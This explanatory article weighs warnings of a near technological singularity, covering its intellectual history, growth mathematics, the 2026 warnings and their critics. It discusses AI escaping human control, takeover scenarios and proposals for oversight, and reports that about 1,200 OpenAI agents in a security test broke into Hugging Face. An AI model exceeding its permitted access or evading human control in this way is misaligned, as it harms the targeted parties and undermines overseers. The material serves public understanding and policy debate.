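# Warnings of a near technological singularity and how well the evidence supports them

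## What a technological singularity is and how the argument for a near one runs

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or control its course. Most versions of the idea involve artificial intelligence (AI). Once machines can design better machines, each improvement could speed up the next. Some scholars and AI developers argue that such a point is probable and perhaps close, and that companies and governments should therefore slow or restrain AI development. Others think this argument misreads growth curves, or that any singularity is far in the future. People on both sides use the word "singularity" for several different things.

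### Origins of the idea

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having an ordinary finite value, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation in which accelerating technology seemed to the two men to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage, which Sandberg (2009) reproduces in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann described a different worry in *Can We Survive Technology?*, which he wrote in the same period. He argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had run short of the geographical and political room that had until then kept it safe.

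The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, records a similar, earlier idea from Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control.

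Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations leave out that proviso. His paper, the founding text of the intelligence explosion, also urged haste. Its opening sentence, which later quotations also tend to leave out, said that human survival depends on building the machine early.

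The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied Ulam's word to Good's mechanism, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in a much more widely read essay. In that essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to be created between 2005 and 2030, and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, people would only get more technical riches than they could absorb. He allowed for several routes to it, including computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which is based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns,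 the claim that technological progress builds on itself and so speeds up.

### Three meanings of one word

In 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, some of them incompatible. He found three main groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had described much the same groups in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

One meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change, the view Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil. On this view, technology helps make more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong form, progress also follows smooth curves, so people can forecast fairly precisely when particular inventions will arrive.

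Vinge's version of the singularity is a prediction horizon. Human brains have produced all technology so far. Once something smarter produces it, people today lose their basis for forecasting, much as a weak chess player cannot predict a master's moves.

A singularity, in the sense of Good's intelligence explosion, is a series of AI improvements that compresses years of progress into months or less because each improvement produces AI that speeds up the next. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the core sense of the word. He distinguishes it from a loose sense, which is fast change with unpredictable results, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

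Yudkowsky complained that people mix these views together, although they support one another only in their mild forms and conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is a prediction beyond the horizon. It also assumes that superhuman designers would keep to a human timetable. People confuse the evidence for these views too. A smooth fall in computer prices supports accelerating change but is not evidence that AI can improve itself. Current warnings mostly combine the explosion and the horizon, with the explosion causing a loss of foresight and control.

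### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on how its rate changes as the growing quantity gets larger. Let A be the size of some quantity, such as the ability of AI systems, and suppose it grows at a rate of k × A^p, where k is a positive constant. If p is 0, A gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If p is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year and always takes the same time to double. This is exponential growth, which people often cite as a sign that a singularity is near, although it never reaches infinity at a finite date. If p is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means each doubling takes less time than the one before and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

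The table starts four such quantities at 1. The hyperbolic one follows the formula 20 / (20 − t), where t is the year.

| Year | Linear, gaining 0.1 a year | Exponential, doubling every 10 years | Exponential, doubling every year | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 32,768 | 4 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 262,144 | 10 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 524,288 | 20 |
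| 19.9 | 2.99 | 3.97 | about 978,000 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 1,048,576 | no finite value |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion | no value |

For nearly all of the first twenty years, the fast exponential is far larger than the hyperbola, which catches up only about ten minutes before the end of year 20. But the exponential is still finite in year 20 and every later year. The hyperbola doubles after 10 years, then after another 5, then another 2.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 20 years, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 20 ends. A mathematical singularity requires doubling times that shrink towards zero, so growth with a fixed doubling time, however short, never produces one. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and self-described sceptic, makes this point in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. By his figures, computing capacity doubled every 18 months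 for some fifty years, growing roughly ten-billion-fold, without any singularity.

AI could produce shrinking doubling times by speeding up the computers it runs on. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI takes over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AI systems doing this work also run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. Computer speed reaches infinity after four years, following the same kind of hyperbola as in the table but over a shorter period. Ord says the example leaves out a good deal, including that each doubling of chip speed has required more labour and capital than the last and that factories need time to produce a new generation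 of chips.

Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity. Chalmers notes that known physics rules it out, and Ord doubts that any researcher in the field believes in it. The claim is that growth might closely follow a hyperbola for a time, before some limit slows it. Felten objected that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that human output has done so over the long run, and that most people would use the word "singularity" if yearly growth rates rose far enough, even if output never became infinite.

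The practical sense of "singularity" is looser than the mathematical one. A quantity that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, so institutions that need a year to pass a rule could lose control of it even though its growth is only exponential. Evidence of hyperbolic growth requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so one observed speed-up is not enough. A doubling time that drops from eight months to four and then stays there is consistent with a switch from one exponential rate to a faster one.

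### How people make AI systems today

The feedback argument is about speeding up the work of developing AI. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, computers run the network over enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the weights little by little so that it predicts the material better. Developers then fine-tune the network using examples of good answers and tasks whose results a program or a person can score. Finally, they add a harness, the surrounding software through which the model uses tools and works on long tasks.

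AI progress comes from four inputs. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same compute. Data is what the model learns from. Experiments show which ideas work. Researchers test changes on small models, discard most of them, and use the rest in the next large training run. Experiments need the same scarce chips as training, so a company with ten times as many researchers would not necessarily make ten times as many discoveries.

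AI could help at several of these points, with very different delays. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because it requires only training new models, while the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Ord also applies it to a mild form in which people still do almost all of the work. The strong form needs no human researchers, so a company that reports the mild form is not necessarily reporting the strong one.

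### The argument in five steps

With those pieces in place, the argument for restraint comes down to five claims:

1. AI progress is accelerating.
2. It will soon yield AI that can do AI research.
3. The feedback from that research outruns diminishing returns, the tendency of each new discovery to cost more effort than the last.
4. The feedback lasts long enough for the process to escape human control.
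5. Restraint is therefore warranted now.

If progress is accelerating (step 1), doubling times should keep shrinking on several independent measures, and in useful work as well as in tests. Steady doubling would count against acceleration, as would gains that depend on spending increases companies cannot sustain. The evidence is hard to interpret because the same progress can be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Ord observes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but because that scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period.

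If progress is not accelerating, there is much less support for the word "soon" in step 2, but the rest of the mechanism does not depend on acceleration. Chalmers argues for superintelligence without assuming it. He reasons that people will build human-level AI, that somebody will extend it beyond the human level, and that this AI will then increase its own intelligence. He allows centuries for the whole sequence. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on Yudkowsky's work, in which machine ability rises at a constant rate. Observers hardly notice the rise while the level is low, and are then astonished at how quickly it crosses the narrow human range.

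AI that can do AI research (step 2) would have to handle the whole job, from choosing questions and designing experiments to writing code and judging results. Complete projects that experienced researchers accept as good work would support the claim that AI can do this. Success on short, automatically checked tasks would not settle it, and lasting failure on open-ended work would be evidence against it. Vinge described a possible result of such a failure, in which hardware performance levels off because nobody can automate the design work behind it, and people live in something like a golden age that is also the end of progress. Without AI that can do research, the feedback never starts, so steps 3 and 4 fail too, and the case for restraint has to rest on other harms.

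Whether feedback outruns diminishing returns (step 3) is the most quantitative of the questions. The useful evidence is how much progress past increases in research effort have produced, and whether a bottleneck would hold back even an unlimited supply of AI researchers. A bottleneck is an input that limits progress however plentiful the others become, and computing power for experiments is the obvious candidate. If returns fall too fast, automation would still speed up progress, possibly by a lot, but the speedup would fade. The argument would then no longer point to a loss of control through an explosion, only to the more familiar problem of a technology that moves faster than the rules for it.

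Escape from human control (step 4) depends on how far the process goes and whether people can steer it in the meantime. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits of speed and intelligence, which would leave AI much room to surpass them. Ord expects the fastest phase to end when developers can no longer shorten the time each round of improvement takes. Vinge concluded that confining a superhuman machine could not work, comparing it to a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler's opposing view that people could confine such machines and still use their results safely. These are arguments from analogy, and tests of whether oversight methods keep working as systems grow more capable would be better evidence. If the process stalled early or stayed under control, the strongest reason for restraint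 would be gone, although Ord points out that even moderately faster AI progress leaves safety research and public deliberation less time to keep up.

Whether to exercise restraint (step 5) is a judgement that no measurement can settle. It depends on how much harm is at stake, what would be lost by slowing down and whether a slowdown would work. Vinge accepted something close to the first four claims but rejected restraint, because he thought the advantages of automation were so compelling that a government that banned it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. A person may also consistently doubt all the earlier claims and still favour precautions, if the possible loss is large enough.

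### A near date, a high probability and a bad outcome

Public debate often combines the questions of whether a singularity is likely, whether it is near and whether it is desirable, but evidence on one is not evidence on the others. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, yet said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was both likely and fairly near, and wanted it sooner. Someone else might give an intelligence explosion a one-in-twenty chance, but believe that if it happened it would be within ten years, because it depends on the present rate of investment.

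The argument also becomes less probable with each uncertain step. If someone gives each of the first four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the steps before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. Whether the outcome would be bad is a separate question. Vinge listed human extinction among the possibilities, but in the same essay he sketched a future in which people became their own successors and lived as long as they liked.

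## Who has warned of it and what they asked for

Public warnings of a singularity are older than today's AI systems. The people who issued them have asked for everything from more research to an outright ban. Many of the best-known warnings give neither a probability nor a date.

### Early warnings

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote one of the first warnings to reach a wide public. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* printed in April 2000, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He pointed out that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, might not require the resources of a large government. Machines smarter than people were only part of his worry. He wanted scientists to refuse work that could do great harm and to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Critics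 answered that he had left out the social forces that shape how people use inventions. The legal scholar John McGinnis later argued that a ban on advanced AI would fail anyway, because governments could hardly verify compliance.

AI researchers took up the question in 2008 through a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in America. AAAI's description of the study listed Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity among the ideas the 25 panellists would examine. The panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported general scepticism about both. They regretted that people focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the wider range of opportunities and problems AI raised. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems.

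One panellist, David McAllester, was much less sceptical. A computer scientist at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, he chaired the panel's group on pace and control. In November 2009 the *Pittsburgh Tribune-Review* published his estimate that the singularity had a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 25 years (by 2034) and a 90 per cent chance within 75 (by 2084). He thought it inevitable that fully automated machines would design better versions of themselves, and he called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He put 80 per cent of the probability between those two dates, so he was warning about this century more than about the next few years. He also expected a period of moderately intelligent, safe machines first, during which people could test ways of keeping later ones safe.

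After that, open letters became the usual form of warning. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised three of the best known. The January 2015 letter, whose signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial but did not ask anyone to slow down. The March 2023 letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, but the laboratories carried on. The third, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

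In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, a group led by the neural network pioneers Bengio and Hinton warned in the journal *Science* that more autonomous AI could cause large-scale social harm and an irreversible loss of human control.

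### The warnings of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI has also accepted independent evaluators, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, a Romanian report that relays *The Guardian*.

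Sixteen days later, 22 researchers published a much more detailed warning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI that automates AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Horvitz, now at Microsoft, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2008–09. The paper came from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, and its authors wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

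Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They treat an explosion as a break from that progress and do not say that one has begun. Their case therefore relies less on past acceleration, step 1 of the argument, than on the automation of research. They write that the best AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research work within a few years, but say only that people should take full automation in that time seriously. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

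The paper includes many caveats. Diminishing returns may slow the feedback, computing power or data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. The paper describes the evidence on these obstacles as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and it has no direct evidence on long training runs. According to the paper, productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems seem to be getting close. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

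Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported the paper's most striking figure without these conditions, describing a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes a matter of weeks. In the paper, progress reaches that pace about a year and a half after full automation, and only if the returns to research stay as high as past data suggest and no other bottleneck appears. But Olson also reported that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

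The authors fear that AI could advance faster than society can adapt, that people could lose control of it, and that whoever has the best systems could escape the usual checks on power. They sort their proposals into three groups, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a short summary from the research organisation where Chan works, gives examples from each:

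- **See what is happening.** Governments would place auditors inside the leading companies. They would also make the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how they divide their research spending.
- **Be able to steer it.** Developers would have to meet safety requirements before continuing. Governments could set a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and would build the means to shut down dangerous experiments. States would work out how to verify an international agreement before they needed one.
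- **Prepare for the effects.** Governments would write emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of control over AI.

Most of these proposals would make it possible to slow down without committing anyone to doing so. A reader who thinks an intelligence explosion has a one-in-ten chance of happening could support nearly all of them. The authors want the preparations made early because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

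Paul Christiano, who had defended the looser use of the word "singularity" against Felten, went much further in three lectures in Toronto in November. He helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings that made ChatGPT possible. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety and security committee. Wiblin (2026) published the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* and stressed that Christiano was speaking only for himself.

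Christiano told his audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, with a "meaningful risk" even within six to twelve months. In the takeover he describes, AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. His warning is about loss of control, step 4 of the argument, although he expects that loss to follow from AI automating AI research. He pointed to an incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

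He said that any figure for the probability is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or class of similar past events to base it on. His own figure was "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He does not expect them to do that, so he hopes the real probability is much lower, but he still considers it exceptionally high. He also placed much of the risk later than the next year, so a headline such as "50 per cent chance of AI takeover next year" would wrongly combine his probability with a separate statement about timing. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until security and oversight are good enough to let them stop later when it matters, and he asked for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

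The most senior company figure to give a warning that month was Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on 22 November, adding that what people do over the next year would greatly affect the world afterwards. According to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site that quoted the post at length, Wang expected coming models to automate AI research and warned that people could lose control of the process. He urged the industry to put safety first, to question whether superintelligence is inevitable, and to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'".

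Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but noticed that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating a deal with China. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a similar bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. Sanders defended the idea by citing Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

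### The dissenters and their reasons

The best-known opponents of these warnings hold different positions. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects step 2 for the present kind of AI. He has argued for years that systems trained mainly to predict text learn too little about how the physical world works, and plan too poorly, to reach human-level intelligence however large they grow. He expects machines with different designs to reach it eventually. He thinks this will happen gradually enough for engineers to make them safe as they go, much as they did with jet engines, and he sees no reason why an intelligent machine should want to dominate anyone. His claim that progress will be gradual matters more to the question of a singularity than his claim about the physical world, because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers and a system with a poor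 grasp of the physical world might still automate it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's doubts about large language models. He has long argued that neural networks fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data, and that larger models will not fix this. Yet he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and two months later he urged the US Senate to regulate AI. He did so because he thinks unreliable systems are also dangerous when millions of people use them, not because he thinks a singularity is near.

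Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, objects to the warnings. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that people who want to develop it safely should do so in the open. He has since complained that end-of-the-world stories do harm, and that executives who ask governments for regulation have a conflict of interest. He is objecting to restraint (step 5) and to the motives of those who ask for it, not disputing how fast AI will improve.

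The Trump administration has rejected restraint mainly on grounds of growth and rivalry. Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and that large companies might ask for safety rules because such rules protect them from competitors. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that believers in a rapid take-off had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave all others behind, but the leading models were bunched together and kept overtaking one another. That was fair evidence that no company had a runaway lead at the time, but weaker evidence of what happens once AI can do most of the research, which by every account it could not do then.

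Some critics on the left reject the idea that superintelligence is coming but still want tighter control of AI. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quoted in its report on Wang, sees no risk of superintelligence. She thinks the danger comes from authoritarian people who use the technology.

### How much the testimony can show

Hinton and Bengio know as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but a Turing Award confers no special authority on whether each round of AI research will make the next one easier or harder, which is a question about research productivity. The 22 authors partly fill this gap, since they include the economist Anton Korinek and Tom Davidson of Forethought, who models this kind of feedback. The AAAI panel, also made up of leading AI researchers, was sceptical overall. Two of its members, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, have now signed a paper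 that treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility. Seventeen years of progress may well justify this shift, but it also shows that the prevailing view among experts can change greatly in a decade or two. Experts also have a poor record on dates. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not tell the experts' predictions from the non-experts'.

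Some of the people issuing these warnings know things that the public does not. Pachocki, Clark, Amodei and Wang can see unreleased models at work, and Christiano's committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Senior people at rival companies have also issued similar warnings within a few months of each other, which gives the warnings some weight. But outsiders cannot check private impressions. Chan and colleagues took their figures for how much research AI now does from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published about themselves, and they call such reporting incomplete and uneven. Outlook India similarly described Wang's post as an executive's assessment, not proof that superintelligence has arrived.

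Insiders also have a commercial interest in these warnings. The Future of Life Institute, which wants people to heed the warnings, concedes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* that big companies have an incentive to create hype around their products. A company that describes its product as almost too powerful to release is also advertising it. Safety rules could also benefit large companies by shutting out smaller competitors. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to treat it as a justification for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

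AI companies also have commercial reasons not to issue warnings, which invite regulation, lawsuits and bills like that of Sanders and Casar, any of which could cost a company far more than the publicity is worth. Huang's company earns more when its customers build faster. LeCun has founded a company to develop the alternative designs he recommends. People who work on AI safety have a stake too: Wiblin introduced Christiano's lectures by urging listeners to take jobs in the field, and Christiano leads a research centre devoted to the problem. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, has less to gain than most. Since nearly everyone prominent in the debate has an interest, what they give up is a better guide than how strongly they speak. By that standard, Amodei's commitment to admit outside evaluators counts for more than Wang's post, which bound Meta to nothing, and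 a halt in training would count for more than either.

Signatures are a poor measure of how many experts agree, because nobody publishes the names of those who declined to sign and the same people tend to sign again. Seven of the 22 people who wrote the September paper had already helped write the 2024 warning in *Science*. Open Philanthropy (2016) found a similar problem in one large collection of AI forecasts, where about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. A long list of famous names shows that informed people hold a view, but measuring what share of researchers hold it requires a survey of people chosen without regard to their opinions.

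The warnings of November 2026 are also less independent than they look. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI news on his blog thezvi, writes that many forecasters revised their expectations in response to one document, an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. He counts Christiano's predictions among the prominent reactions to it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the assessment the biggest influence on its own revision. Christiano in turn influenced Hinton. The Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, relaying the *Daily Mail*, quotes Hinton as saying that he used to warn audiences about the next ten years, until he heard Christiano talk about the next 18 months.

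Suppose a reader gives a near singularity a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) and thinks an expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if one is coming as if it is not. Warnings from five experts who reached their views independently would double the odds five times, to 32 to 9, or about 78 per cent. If all five are passing on the same report, the odds double only once, to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. The real case lies in between, since Christiano, for instance, also drew on the Hugging Face incident and on what he had seen of the field over several months. Still, the reader would do better to examine METR's assessment than to count the people it alarmed.

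People can call for caution without thinking that disaster is likely. The open letters of 2015, 2023 and 2025 contain no probabilities, and Chan and colleagues argue in their abstract from high stakes and great uncertainty. McAllester once told the *New Yorker* that he was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty of safety for the next fifty years. Someone who is only 95 per cent certain of safety could sign most of these texts in good faith. Those who do give probabilities often give them for different events. McAllester gave odds for a singularity, Hinton for human extinction and Christiano for a takeover under the most reckless conditions, so an average of the three would not estimate the probability of any one event.

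More testimony may not resolve the disagreement. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts have no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research. It traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works, such as how much a shortage of computing power would slow it. Two experts with different assumptions can each become more confident in their own view after seeing the same new data, so it is more useful to study their assumptions than their confidence.

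## Growth models of self-improving AI

Many of the assumptions experts disagree about concern step 3 of the argument, the claim that the feedback from AI research is stronger than diminishing returns. Growth models represent the strength of each effect as a number, so experts can see which number they disagree about.

### Good's argument as a set of premises

Good argued in a few sentences that machines would design ever better machines. He did not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. If each improvement is half the size of the last, the improvements can go on forever without adding up to more than twice the first.

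Chalmers set the argument out in a form that exposes these gaps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

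Each holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a biological machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should manage it much faster. He admitted that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult.

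The second premise holds if people build the first human-level AI with what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain is not obviously extendible either, since a more accurate simulation is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this premise is easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

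The third premise contains Good's explosion. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers and can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If every generation does the same, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. This requires every increase in intelligence to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and thought it was the most promising place to attack the argument. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

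Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis only briefly. He suggested that Alan Turing was relatively little better at designing things than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. A journal later printed 26 responses to his paper, and in his reply Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

Chalmers showed that the argument works for some individual abilities, so it does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Having more of the ability must make a system proportionately better at creating systems with that ability, as is plausible for programming. An explosion in programming ability would matter to everyone else only if it also increased other abilities, such as skill in science or war. Chalmers thought it probably would, but considered this an open question.

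His premises don't specify how long each generation takes. If each of the 49 generations took two years, the hundredfold gain would take 98 years, too slow to call an explosion. Predicting a date requires an equation for the speed of progress.

### The growth equation

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Let R be the research input, the amount of work that goes into improving that software. The standard model is:

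growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52 per cent faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the pace of the same group of researchers by about 29 per cent.

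While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire researchers. If R grows by a steady percentage each year, S eventually grows at a steady rate too, and doubles r = λ/β times for every doubling of cumulative research input. Economists can estimate r, the returns to research, from historical records of research spending and software progress.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R, and absorbing the constants into k, gives:

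growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as S rises, and growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as S rises. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. This ratio is below 1 when r is above 1, and the doubling times then add up to a finite total, equal to the length of the first doubling divided by (1 − ratio).

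In the table, the first doubling takes 4 months and λ is 0.6, so only β differs between the columns.

| | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.2 (r = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, as a multiple of the last | 1.11 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Gain after 12 months | 6.7-fold | 8-fold | 9.4-fold | 26-fold |
| Months until a 1,024-fold gain | 67 | 40 | 30 | 15.5 |
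| Months until a roughly millionfold gain | 256 | 80 | 45 | 16.45 |
| Months until the formula reaches infinity | never | never | 60 | 16.52 |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 changes the long-run outcome from growth that fades to growth that diverges. But after a year of full automation the two cases still look similar, with gains of 6.7-fold and 9.4-fold. It would therefore be hard to tell from rapid software improvement in that first year which curve it was following.

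The growth rate can also keep falling without growth ever stopping. With r = 0.8, the software in this model has no ceiling and reaches a millionfold gain after about 21 years. Returns diminish less sharply here than in Chalmers's example, where the total gain never passed 21 per cent.

### Physical limits and finite jumps

With r = 3, every gain beyond a factor of a million arrives in the last two days before the formula reaches infinity. No real process could grow that way to infinity, because a calculation needs some minimum number of operations, a chip can perform only so many per second, and energy is finite. Practical limits would apply sooner. By the tenth doubling, the formula allows only ten days per doubling, whereas a large training run can take three months or more. Progress would have to depart from the formula at some point, but the equation does not determine when.

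The amount of room for improvement therefore matters as much as r. If software can improve only tenfold before it meets a hard limit, it reaches that limit in about 10 months with r = 3 and about 15 months with r = 0.8, a difference of about five months. If it can improve a thousandfold, it takes 15.5 months with r = 3 and five and a half years with r = 0.8.

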